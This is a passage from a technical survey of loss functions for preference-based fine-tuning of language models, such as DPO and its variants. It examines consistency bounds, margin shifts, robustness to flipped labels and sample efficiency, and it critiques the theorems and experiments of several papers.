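In the proof's example, no model can get the loss noticeably below $\log 2$, its value before DPO's first update. A developer would see from the training curve that the model had learned almost nothing.

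It is also unclear whether language models meet the assumptions. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models are equicontinuous because they represent continuous functions, but a family of continuous functions need not be equicontinuous. For example, every linear score is continuous, but if the weights can be arbitrarily large, so can the margin between any two responses with different features. Equicontinuity requires a limit on how fast scores can change that is shared by all models in the family, as in the Lipschitz-constrained networks that Mao and colleagues use as an example.

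Another difficulty is that the theorem can't apply literally to a model with a finite vocabulary and a fixed context window. Such a model has only finitely many possible prompts and responses, so if every $\varepsilon > 0$ had a pair meeting the equicontinuity condition, a single pair would have to meet it for all $\varepsilon$. Every model would then tie on that pair, which contradicts regularity. A weaker version can still apply. If no model in $\mathcal H$ reaches a margin of more than 0.01 on some pair, a uniform bound can guarantee nothing until the excess logistic loss is below 0.01.

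*Ranking with Abstention* offers one response, which is to let the model abstain, for a fixed penalty, when two items are closer than a chosen distance $d$. With this option, Mao and colleagues obtain a valid bound for the hinge loss and linear models with weights of norm at most $W$, with $\Gamma(t) = t/\min(Wd,1)$. In an image-ranking experiment with a penalty of 0.1, the best nonzero distance they tried reduced the average abstention loss only from 8.33% to 8.25%.

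### Forcing every margin to be large

Mohri and Zhong instead consider models that separate every two responses by at least $\gamma$. They also assume that for each pair, some model in $\mathcal H$ has a margin of exactly $\gamma$ and another has exactly $-\gamma$. For a convex, nonincreasing loss, this gives an H-consistency bound with

$$\Gamma(t) = \frac{t}{\varphi(-\gamma)-\varphi(\gamma)}.$$

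A mistake now means a margin of $-\gamma$ or worse. The conditional risk at $-\gamma$ exceeds the risk at $\gamma$ by $|2\eta-1|\,[\varphi(-\gamma)-\varphi(\gamma)]$, so each mistake adds to the surrogate risk in proportion to what it adds to the ranking error. For the logistic loss, the factor in square brackets is $\gamma$. The paper measures $\gamma$ before multiplication by $\beta$, so its coefficient for DPO is $1/(\beta\gamma)$. If every margin is at least 0.5 after that multiplication, an excess logistic risk of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.04, compared with 0.20 from the square-root bound, ignoring the gaps.

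The assumption is demanding. To separate 1,000 responses to one prompt by at least 0.5 each, a model needs scores that span about 500. Mohri and Zhong also point out that if a continuous network reverses its preference between two responses as the prompt varies continuously, the margin must pass through zero, which violates the assumption. Strictly, then, the theorem applies only to models that are discontinuous or whose preferences don't change with the prompt.

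Even where the assumption holds, minimising the loss can give the wrong order. In the previous section's 60/60/95 example, if a scores above b, swapping their scores lowers the average logistic loss by 0.05 times the gap between them. The swap leaves the distances between the three scores unchanged, so the minimum margin still holds. The minimiser therefore ranks b above a for every $\gamma$. The H-consistency bound remains true because the minimizability gap is positive. In the paper, a margin is "necessary and sufficient" for H-consistency in the sense that such a bound exists, which doesn't imply that minimising the loss gives the best ranking.

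### Letting the logits grow

Mohri and Zhong also prove consistency without a fixed margin. They assume that there are finitely many pairs, that annotators are unanimous, and that some model in $\mathcal H$ ranks every pair correctly and stays in $\mathcal H$ when all its logits are multiplied by any positive number. Scaling up the logits makes the margins as large as desired, which shrinks the coefficient $1/(\beta\gamma)$ towards zero.

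This theorem and the negative result can't both apply to the same network, because if logits can grow without limit, so can margins, which rules out equicontinuity.

The conclusion also holds without the scaling argument. If the rarest pair makes up a fraction $p$ of comparisons, misranking it adds at least $p\log 2$ to the average loss. Once the average loss falls below $p\log 2$, every pair must be in the right order, whatever the size of the margins. Unanimity of the labels matters more, because without it the loss can't approach zero. If 30% of labels on a pair favour the other response, increasing the margin past 0.85 raises the pair's expected logistic loss.

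### Shifting the loss

Since a hard constraint is impractical, Mohri and Zhong propose replacing $\varphi(u)$ with $\varphi(u-\gamma)$. With this shift, a correctly ordered pair keeps a substantial loss until its margin exceeds $\gamma$. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, already uses a fixed shift of this kind. Write $R_{\varphi,\gamma}$ for the average shifted loss and $M_{\varphi,\gamma}$ for its minimizability gap. The bound is

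$$R(h)-R^*(\mathcal H)+M(\mathcal H) \le \frac{R_{\varphi,\gamma}(h)-R_{\varphi,\gamma}^*(\mathcal H)+M_{\varphi,\gamma}(\mathcal H)}{\varphi(-\gamma)} + A_\gamma(\mathcal H).$$

The last term, the margin approximation gap, is the average over pairs of the lowest shifted risk in $\mathcal H$ divided by $\varphi(-\gamma)$, minus the average lowest ranking error. Substituting the definitions makes every term that depends on the model set cancel, which leaves

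$$R(h) \le \frac{R_{\varphi,\gamma}(h)}{\varphi(-\gamma)}.$$

This bound holds because a misranked label has a shifted loss of at least $\varphi(-\gamma)$. It also holds at $\gamma = 0$, where it becomes the bound with $\log 2$ above, so it can't show that a margin is necessary.

The shifted loss is also continuous and nonincreasing, so the negative result applies to it by the same single-pair argument. Its excess over the best available value goes to zero while the ranking error stays at 1. The new bound still holds only because $A_\gamma$ is then close to 1, which allows any error.

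The bound is loose even for an unrestricted model. If every pair has $\eta = 0.75$, the exact minimiser of the logistic loss has a ranking error of 25%, but the bound is 81% without a shift and 76% with $\gamma = 1$. The calibration bound from the second section gives 25%, because the excess risk is zero.

The shift also changes what the loss recovers. Setting the slope of the conditional risk to zero for the shifted logistic loss gives

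$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = \frac{1+e^{u-\gamma}}{1+e^{-u-\gamma}}.$$

| Shift | Minimising margin at $\eta=0.55$ | at $\eta=0.75$ | at $\eta=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0$ | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.94 |
| $\gamma=1$ | 0.37 | 1.78 | 3.90 |
| $\gamma=5$ | 3.50 | 5.69 | 7.89 |

The sign of the margin is always right because the shifted loss has a negative slope, $-\sigma(\gamma)$, at zero. But at $\eta = 0.75$ and $\gamma = 1$, the sigmoid turns the margin of 1.78 into 86% instead of 75%. A developer who knows $\gamma$ can still use the formula above to recover 75% from a free margin.

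That correction isn't enough when each response has a single score. As with the squared loss, the best margins under Bradley-Terry aren't additive. In the earlier example with preferences of 70%, 70% and 84%, they are 1.43, 1.43 and 2.53 for $\gamma = 1$, but the first two sum to 2.86. The minimiser therefore doesn't recover the reward, and changing $\beta$ afterwards won't generally produce the RLHF policy.

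With the exponential loss, the shift multiplies the loss on every label by the same constant, since $e^{-(u-\gamma)} = e^{\gamma}e^{-u}$. The minimiser therefore stays the same, and Mohri and Zhong show that $\gamma$ also cancels from the bound. In plain gradient descent, the only effect is a larger step size.

### Margins that depend on the responses

A fixed shift demands the same separation between near-synonyms as between a good answer and a bad one. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), the method that Mohri and Zhong recommend, makes the shift proportional to a distance $\Delta$ between the responses:

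$$-\log\sigma\big(u-\tau\,\Delta(y,y')\big).$$

The distance could come from text embeddings or the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other. A developer with a trusted reward model could instead use the difference between the rewards of the two responses, which would train the policy to copy the reward model's confidence.

SA-DPO leaves DPO's loss almost unchanged on near-identical responses and adds a shift on distinct ones. The paper presents this as relaxing DPO's margin on similar responses, but DPO has no shift to relax, and its best margin is the log-odds of the preference. The description fits SimPO better, since SimPO applies the same shift to every pair. Under SA-DPO, pairs with the same preference probability but different distances get different margins. At $\eta = 0.75$, the best free margin is 1.10 for near-identical responses and 1.78 where $\tau\Delta = 1$,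 so recovering the probability from a margin also requires the distance.

Mohri and Zhong prove a bound for the structure-aware loss, but only after dividing the loss on each pair by $\varphi(-\tau\Delta)$. The SA-DPO objective above omits the resulting weight, $1/\varphi(-\tau\Delta)$. For the logistic loss, this weight is 1.44 for identical responses and 0.47 where $\tau\Delta = 2$, so the loss in the theorem weights identical responses about three times as heavily. They also argue that the coefficient of the uniform bound explodes as the smallest required margin approaches zero, but for the logistic loss $1/\varphi(-\gamma)$ only rises to $1/\log 2$, or 1.44. The paper reports better results from SA-DPO than from DPO, but these theorems don't explain them.

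### The margin-capacity profile

A network may be unable to reach the margin that a shifted loss demands. If no margin can exceed $K$, the shifted loss on a label can't fall below $\varphi(K-\gamma)$. Mohri and Zhong divide this by $\varphi(-\gamma)$ to get what they call the margin-capacity profile,

$$\rho = \frac{\varphi(K-\gamma)}{\varphi(-\gamma)}.$$

The profile is the bound on ranking error for a model that gives every label the largest possible margin, so a smaller value means a better bound. The paper compares the logistic loss with polynomial hinge losses, $\max(0,1-u)^k$, whose profile is $(1-K/(1+\gamma))^k$ when $\gamma > K$. This profile falls as $k$ rises, and the paper concludes that a cubic hinge gives better guarantees than the logistic loss for models of limited capacity. The table gives the profile for $K = 1$.

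| Loss | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Cubic hinge | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Exponential | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

These numbers are upper bounds. The model they apply to ranks every label correctly, so its actual ranking error is zero for every loss and every $\gamma$. A lower profile therefore doesn't show that training with that loss produces fewer mistakes.

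The profiles also rise with $\gamma$, except for the exponential loss. By the paper's formula, the profile of every polynomial hinge approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows, as it does for bounded losses. Yet the paper describes the cubic hinge's profile as decaying like $1/\gamma^3$ and contrasts it with bounded losses.

A larger margin can still improve the full bound, which adds an excess loss $\epsilon$ to the numerator. With the logistic loss and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a shift of 2 lowers the bound from 15% to 7% if $K = 5$, but no shift lowers it by as much as one percentage point if $K = 1$. This calculation keeps $\epsilon$ fixed as the shift grows, although $\epsilon$ may change in training.

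Mohri and Zhong place IPO's squared loss next to the squared hinge in their hierarchy. Their theorems assume a nonincreasing loss, but the squared loss rises once a margin passes its target. The profile formula still works when $\gamma > K$, because no model can reach that region, but it doesn't work for a network that can exceed the target.

The profile also does not account for what minimising a loss recovers. The unshifted cubic hinge gives a free margin of 0.27 at $\eta = 0.75$, but its link is not the logistic sigmoid, even after rescaling, so minimising it does not generally recover the KL-regularized optimal policy under Bradley-Terry.

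### Policies that cannot express the true reward

These bounds all concern ranking error, whereas Gopalan and colleagues study how limited capacity affects the policy. They prove that minimising the DPO loss selects the implicit reward, among those the policy class can express, whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence. The divergence weights each pair of responses by how often annotators compare it. These weights don't affect the solution if the class can express the true reward, but otherwise they can determine which response the policy favours.

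In the one-parameter example, DPO makes the best response, B, less likely whenever comparisons of A with C are more than 3.65 times as common as each of the other comparisons. The table shows the resulting policies for $\beta = 1$. The RLHF policy maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty within the same one-parameter class.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
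| Reference | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal numbers of comparisons | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, A–C comparisons 10 times as common | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| RLHF | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 |

With the unbalanced data, DPO makes the policy worse than the reference, even though preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the reference covers every response. Gopalan and colleagues prove this for large $\beta$, where they can approximate implicit rewards by a linear function of the parameters. In this example the margins are exactly linear in $\theta$, so the same result holds for every $\beta$.

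RLHF with an accurate reward can't lower the average reward in this way. The reference policy belongs to the class and has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the RLHF objective must have at least as high an average reward. An H-consistency guarantee would not have prevented DPO's failure. On the unbalanced data, DPO learns the ranking A, C, B, which has the lower ranking error of the two available (36% against 64%). That ranking fits the dataset's comparisons best, but it is a poor guide to which response the policy should produce.

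Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary number $\delta(y)$ to each response's implicit reward during training. These numbers can absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. To stop them from absorbing the useful part as well, AuxDPO requires

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = 0,$$

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. In the example, this means that A and B must have the same auxiliary value. The rewards 1, 2 and 0 then split into $-0.5$, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which the auxiliary numbers supply. This fits all three preferences exactly, so $v = -0.5$ however often annotators compare each pair.

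For large $\beta$, this is also the RLHF solution. At $\beta = 1$ it only approximates that solution, with an average reward of 1.20 compared with 1.42 for RLHF. Language models raise another problem because they usually have far more parameters than the dataset has responses. If the gradients at those responses are linearly independent, only $\delta = 0$ meets the constraint on the dataset, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. In practice, Gopalan and colleagues impose the constraint through a penalty, so the effect depends on the penalty's weight.

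An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 25.4% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro correctly before training on UltraFeedback. After training, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's improvement is large, but it doesn't show that the method worked by correcting this error.

Wills and colleagues distinguish this kind of misspecification from their own subject, preferences that no score can express. They also derive rates at which the error from limited capacity shrinks as a ReLU network grows. A second parameter would let the policy in the one-parameter example express the reward exactly, but more parameters wouldn't help in the 60/60/95 example, where each response already has its own score. Like a larger network, AuxDPO can't remove the triangle-curl term, because its auxiliary numbers also give each response a single value.

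## How do noisy labels and finite data change the choice of loss?

So far we have assumed that every label records what the annotator prefers. But annotators also misclick, misread instructions and rush, so some labels are the opposite of what they intended. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu et al., 2025) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets are corrupted or inconsistent. These figures are hard to interpret because we can't tell from a single label on a pair whether it is a mistake or a sincere minority opinion.

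### Labels flipped at random

Suppose random errors reverse each label with the same probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$, whatever the pair. A recorded label favours $y$ if the annotator prefers $y$ and no error occurs, or prefers $y'$ and an error does. The preference probability in the recorded data is therefore

$$\tilde\eta = (1-\varepsilon)\eta + \varepsilon(1-\eta) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\eta.$$

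It follows that $2\tilde\eta - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)(2\eta-1)$, so the majority preference stays the same. If the margin can be set freely for each pair, every calibrated loss still gives it the right sign.

Label noise shrinks the optimal logistic margin. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a preference probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, and the optimal margin falls from 2.20 to 1.52. Even a unanimous preference becomes 0.9, so no optimal margin can exceed 2.20.

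For the squared loss, label flips at rate $\varepsilon$ shrink the best margin $2\eta-1$ by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ on every pair. The minimising scores depend linearly on these margins, so they shrink by the same factor. If each response can have any score, an IPO developer who knows the flip rate can correct for this exactly by training with $(1-2\varepsilon)\beta$ instead of $\beta$.

No such rescaling works for DPO, because label noise shrinks log-odds unevenly. Suppose annotators follow Bradley-Terry and prefer A to B and B to C by 9 to 1, and hence A to C by 81 to 1. After 10% of labels flip, the three preference probabilities are 82%, 82% and 89%, with log-odds of 1.52, 1.52 and 2.09. Bradley-Terry requires the third log-odds to equal the sum of the first two, which is 3.03, so the recorded preferences no longer fit the model. If annotators compare the pairs equally often, the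 logistic loss fits a margin of 1.28 between A and B and between B and C, instead of the noise-free 2.20. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference, the policy then produces A 74% of the time instead of 89%.

The order is still right in this example, but it can be wrong if annotators compare the pairs unevenly. Suppose they compare only three pairs, and prefer A to C by 150 to 1, B to D by 9 to 1, and D to C by 9 to 1. Bradley-Terry then implies that B beats C by 81 to 1, so A has a higher reward than B. The logistic loss recovers this order from clean labels. If 10% of the labels are flipped, it puts A's reward 2.14 above C's and B's reward $1.516+1.516 = 3.03$ above C's, so it ranks B above A however many labels there are.

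### Losses that random flips do not bias

A loss is symmetric if $\varphi(u)+\varphi(-u)$ equals the same constant $K$ for every margin. Substituting $\varphi(-u) = K-\varphi(u)$ into the conditional risk gives

$$C_\eta(u) = (2\eta-1)\,\varphi(u) + (1-\eta)K.$$

Random flips multiply $2\eta-1$ by $1-2\varepsilon$, which leaves the minimising margin unchanged. Averaged over the data, the risk on flipped labels is

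$$\tilde R_\varphi = (1-2\varepsilon)R_\varphi + \varepsilon K.$$

This holds for every model, so a model with lower risk than another on clean labels also has lower risk on flipped ones. The result therefore doesn't require free margins or a large network.

With the sigmoid and ramp losses, the size of the preference no longer matters, because for any $\eta$ above one half the best margin is whatever makes $\varphi(u)$ smallest. For the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^u)$, that margin is infinite. The ramp loss, $\max(0,\min(1,\tfrac12-\tfrac u2))$, is smallest at every margin of 1 or more. Neither loss has a link that recovers $\eta$, so neither can lead to the KL-regularized optimal policy in general.

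The only decreasing losses that are both symmetric and convex are the "unhinged" loss, $1-u$, and rescaled versions of it. If $\varphi$ is convex, then $K-\varphi(-u)$ is concave. Symmetry makes the two equal, so $\varphi$ is both convex and concave, and its graph must be a straight line. The unhinged loss has expected value $1-(2\eta-1)u$, which has no lower bound, so it works only if the scores are bounded some other way. If annotators compare all pairs equally often and the bound is on the sum of squared scores, the best scores are proportional to each response's wins minus its losses. In the 60/60/95 example, the unhinged loss would therefore rank b above a, as the squared loss does.

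### Symmetric losses in preference optimization

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SymPO, which applies the sigmoid and ramp losses to DPO's margin. The goal is to guarantee that the trained policy earns a higher average true reward than the reference policy.

They first show that a correct ranking is enough for this. For any policy $\pi$ with the same support as the reference,

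$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r,\ \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

If the implicit reward ranks responses as the true reward $r$ does, then $r$ and $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rise together, so their covariance is positive. A positive covariance is a modest guarantee, because even a tiny shift in the right direction produces one.

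In their second theorem, they claim that minimising any classification-calibrated loss gives such a ranking. They assume that the majority always prefers the response with the higher true reward and that every pair has a positive probability of appearing in the data. The 60/60/95 example meets both conditions, yet minimising the logistic loss ranks b above a. The proof fails because it applies calibration, a result about free margins, to differences of scores. The sigmoid loss does recover any majority order, as shown in the fifth section, and the same argument applies to the ramp loss.

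Nishimori and colleagues also claim to cover errors whose rate depends on whether the first or second response wins. Their example is an annotator who favours GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 regardless of quality. They argue that swapping the two responses at random turns such errors into uniform flips at the average rate. Swapping equalizes the average rates, but the rate on a given pair can still depend on which response wins. Suppose GPT-4's response always comes first and 60% of annotators prefer the other response. If errors reverse 40% of the labels against GPT-4 and none of the labels in its favour, 64% of the recorded labels favour GPT-4. A symmetric loss then ranks the wrong response first. The claim is correct if each pair is equally likely to appear in either order. This averages out a bias towards the first position but not a bias towards one model.

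In their first experiment, a network learned from 10,000 comparisons to assign rewards to images of handwritten digits. Each image's true reward was its digit, and the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model before flips were added. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the network scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
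|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The logistic loss's decline probably happened because the network, which trained for 100 epochs, fitted many of the wrong labels. If a model is confident enough to give a flipped label a margin of $-3$, the slope of the logistic loss there is 0.95 in size, against 0.05 for the sigmoid loss, so the sigmoid loss puts much less pressure on the network to fit that label. A biased minimiser can't explain the decline. The experiment paired images at random, so with unlimited labels the logistic loss would still order the digits correctly at any flip rate below one half.

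The second experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's answers against reference responses. As the added label flips rose from zero to 40%, the win rate on UltraFeedback fell from 60.3% to 55.5% for DPO and from 63.3% to 60.7% for the sigmoid loss. Errors in the original labels could explain the sigmoid loss's 3-point lead without added flips, but so could a difference in regularization, since all methods used $\beta = 0.1$. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied only the sampling of answers, so they don't show how much results would change between training runs.

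### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows $\varepsilon$ can keep the logistic loss and subtract the effect of the flips. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace $\varphi$ with

$$\hat\varphi(u) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(u) - \varepsilon\,\varphi(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

A correct label contributes $\hat\varphi(u)$ and a flipped one contributes $\hat\varphi(-u)$. Weighting these by their probabilities, $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, cancels the $\varphi(-u)$ terms and leaves $\varphi(u)$. The average corrected loss on noisy labels therefore equals the average original loss on clean ones, for any model. The corrected loss thus recovers from unlimited noisy labels whatever the original loss recovers from unlimited clean ones, such as the Bradley-Terry reward.

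For the logistic loss, $\varphi(-u) = \varphi(u)+u$, so the formula simplifies to

$$\hat\varphi(u) = \log(1+e^{-u}) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,u.$$

This loss, called robust DPO or rDPO, is still convex, but it decreases without limit as the margin grows. On a finite dataset with one label per pair, a flexible model can make it arbitrarily negative. Ordinary DPO also drives margins to infinity on such a dataset, but its gradient shrinks toward zero as they grow, whereas rDPO's never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ in size. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ this minimum is 2, twice the steepest slope of the ordinary logistic loss.

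Conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier proposal by Mitchell, has the opposite effect. It minimises $(1-\varepsilon)\varphi(u)+\varepsilon\varphi(-u)$ on the noisy labels, which amounts to flipping them a second time. For $\eta = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best margin shrinks further, from 1.52 to 1.13. But cDPO also keeps the margin on any single label finite, at 2.20 here, which helps when data are scarce.

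Another option is to include the flips in the model's prediction and minimise $-\log[\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(u)]$. The expected loss is lowest when the prediction in brackets equals $\tilde\eta$, which happens exactly when $\sigma(u) = \eta$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss as biased because its average on noisy labels differs from the clean DPO loss, but this difference doesn't bias the minimiser. The loss is bounded by $-\log\varepsilon$, which limits the influence of a flipped label, but it isn't convex.

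The experimental evidence for rDPO is mixed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons with 40% of labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward from a sentiment classifier was 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO on clean labels, compared with 0.90 for SLiC, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. The clean labels were based on the same classifier's scores, with near-ties excluded, so all disagreement in the data was random error, as rDPO assumes.

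In the Llama experiment, by contrast, rDPO did no better than DPO, even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rate on UltraFeedback was 55.2% for rDPO and 55.5% for DPO. This may not be a fair test, because the rDPO formula in their appendix adds the loss on the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which would make it a rescaled version of cDPO. The appendix must contain at least one misprint, because its formula for cDPO would reverse every label when $\varepsilon=0$, yet cDPO performed as well as DPO in that case. The printed formulas therefore don't show which loss they ran.

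### When errors depend on the pair

All these methods assume a single flip rate, but annotators are more likely to confuse two similar answers than a good one and a bad one. Suppose half the pairs have no errors, the other half have a flip rate of 40%, and a developer corrects all of them for the average rate of 20%. For pairs with a true preference probability of 90%, the corrected value $(\tilde\eta-0.2)/0.6$ is 63% for the noisy pairs and 117% for the clean ones, so the corrected loss has no finite minimiser on the clean pairs. Overestimating a uniform rate does similar harm. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, the corrected value for a 90% preference is 103%.

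Symmetric losses are less sensitive to this. If every pair's flip rate is below one half, each pair keeps its majority, and a model that can match all the majorities still has the lowest risk. A limited model must get some pairs wrong, and uneven flips can change which errors give the lowest risk. This can happen even with the ranking error, which is itself a symmetric loss. In the previous section's one-parameter example, where annotators compared A with C three times as often as each other pair, the ranking A, C, B had the lowest ranking error, 48.4%. If errors reverse 10% of the labels on A against C and none elsewhere, that ranking's error on the recorded labels rises to 51.1%, and the opposite ranking looks better.

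If the flip rate on a pair exceeds one half, the recorded majority is wrong. No loss can correct this, because a population that actually held the opposite preference would produce the same labels.

Cao and colleagues address label noise that varies between annotators. Their method estimates each annotator's reliability during training and combines it with the policy's current predictions to estimate the probability that each label is correct. For example, suppose an annotator is right 90% of the time but prefers a response that the model gives only a 5% chance of winning. The label then has a 32% probability of being correct, so the training loss gives a weight of 0.32 to the label and 0.68 to its reverse. The developer doesn't need to know any flip rate in advance, but needs records of who labelled what. Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true reliabilities if the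 model's preference probabilities are exactly right. The proof therefore doesn't cover the main risk, that confident but mistaken predictions lead the method to discount the annotators who could correct them.

### How many comparisons does DPO need?

Even without errors, a finite dataset gives only an estimate of the average loss. Wills and colleagues bound the resulting error for ReLU networks whose scores they clip to lie between $-B$ and $B$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the draw of $n$ labelled pairs, the network with the lowest average logistic loss on the data satisfies

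$$\text{excess logistic risk} \le C(L_0N_0)^{-4s/d} + \frac{\mathcal I(f^*)}{24} + 8\,\mathfrak R_n + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The first term is the approximation error, which falls as the network gets deeper ($L_0$) or wider ($N_0$). The number of input dimensions is $d$, and $s$, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the ideal scores are. The second term is the structural error from preferences that no scores can fit, measured by the triangle-curl. The last two terms are estimation error. The Rademacher complexity, $\mathfrak R_n$, measures how well the network's scores can match random signs on $n$ inputs, on average. The largest possible loss on one label is $M = \log(1+e^{2B})$. If training stops short of the lowest average loss, the shortfall adds to the bound.

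A larger network has a smaller approximation error but usually a higher Rademacher complexity. Wills and colleagues don't work out the best size for a given $n$, so the theorem gives no explicit rate of convergence.

For a language model, the bound is far too loose to be useful. With $B = 5$, $n = 60{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the last term alone is 0.11, which allows accuracy to fall 47 percentage points below the best. Reducing that term enough to guarantee accuracy within one point of the best would take about 300 billion comparisons. With 1,000 input dimensions and $s=1$, halving the approximation term requires multiplying $L_0N_0$ by $2^{250}$. A network that can memorise random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to $B$, which makes the third term about 40.

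Label errors affect the bound through its structural term. Random flips can make Bradley-Terry preferences violate the model, as in the 9-to-1 chain above, so this term can be positive even if the intended preferences fit the model exactly. The guarantee also applies to agreement with the recorded labels, and the accuracy lost on clean labels is larger by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 5 when 40% of labels flip.

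### What a less efficient loss costs

Several losses recover the Bradley-Terry reward from unlimited data. With limited data, some may need fewer labels than others, which might guide a developer's choice, but only when several pairs share parameters and the loss determines how to weigh the evidence from each. When each pair has a free margin, all of these losses need the same number of labels, because each converts the observed win frequency into a margin through its own link.

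In the limit of many labels, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than maximum likelihood, which here means minimising the logistic loss. This holds if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the model can express the reward, the labels are independent, and the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, apply the classical result, the Cramér-Rao bound, to logistic preferences.

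As the third section showed, losses with a Bradley-Terry link have the logistic slope multiplied by an even weight $w$. In estimation, $w$ determines how much each comparison counts. Suppose a model has one unknown parameter $\theta$, whose true value is 1. In half the comparisons the two responses' rewards differ by $\theta$, and in the other half they differ by $3\theta$. To match the precision of the logistic loss, the exponential loss needs 1.09 times as many labels and the Savage loss needs 1.56 times as many. The Savage loss does worse because it gives little weight to the comparisons with a difference of $3\theta$, which provide about two thirds of the information. The squared loss is excluded because it doesn't recover $\theta$ even from unlimited data.

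This advantage of the logistic loss is small compared with the bias that flipped labels cause. If errors flip 10% of the labels in this example, the estimate with unlimited data is about 0.64 instead of 1 with the logistic loss, 0.63 with the exponential loss and 0.66 with the Savage loss. A correction that uses the flip rate removes the bias but needs more data. Using a likelihood that models the flips requires 2.8 times as many labels as the logistic loss on clean data, and rDPO requires 3.3 times as many.

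Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that label flips multiply the number of samples rDPO needs by roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%. This factor is the ratio of the upper bounds on sample size for noisy and clean labels, so the actual increase can be larger, as it is here.

### Six losses on one estimation problem

Jourdan and colleagues compared all six losses from the first section in a simulation and found that they performed about equally well. They estimated the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, drawing the true mean at random between 1 and 2. Each observation was a pair of independent samples and a label that always favoured the sample with the higher probability density, which is the one closer to the mean. Each estimator minimised the negative log-likelihood of the samples plus one of the six losses, applied to the difference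 in log-density between the preferred and rejected samples.

The design makes a large difference between the losses unlikely. All six estimators share a term that uses the samples, which are enough on their own to estimate the mean. The problem is also symmetric about the true mean, so errors in the preference term cancel there whichever loss it contains. The labels are deterministic, so there are no intermediate preference probabilities that only some losses would recover. The result is therefore weak evidence that the losses would perform equally well on human preferences.

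The constants reported by Jourdan and colleagues imply that preferences with logistic labels, rather than deterministic ones, would add only about 17% to the information in the samples. In their simulations with finite samples, the estimator that used logistic labels did worse than the one that used the samples alone, although its asymptotic variance is lower in theory. Asymptotic efficiency can therefore be a poor guide to which estimator works best on a real dataset.

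Dropping the surrogate loss made a bigger difference than switching between the six. Each deterministic label shows which side of the midpoint between the two samples the mean lies on. Jourdan and colleagues prove that the error of any estimate consistent with all the labels shrinks as $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for estimators based on the logistic loss. But the faster rate depends on the labels being free of errors. A single flipped label whose midpoint is 0.5 above the true mean would require the estimate to be at least 0.5 too high. With enough correct labels alongside it, no estimate would be consistent with all the labels.

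## Do these distinctions show up in trained language models?

Researchers have compared language models trained with several of these losses. Most of these comparisons measure how often a judge prefers the model's text, and this rate can be almost the same for two losses that recover quite different things.

### Six losses on one summarization task

Tang and colleagues ran an early comparison of all six losses in 2024. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on a public dataset of human comparisons between summaries, and used it to relabel the dataset. They then trained smaller T5X models, the policies, on the new labels for 20,000 steps, using each loss with a range of $\beta$ values and two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, the preference model compared the policy's summaries with those of a strong fixed opponent on 256 prompts. The paper says these "Large" policies have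 110 million parameters, but elsewhere says its "large-sized" models have 700 million. The smaller figure is probably a mistake, since the standard T5 Large has about 770 million.

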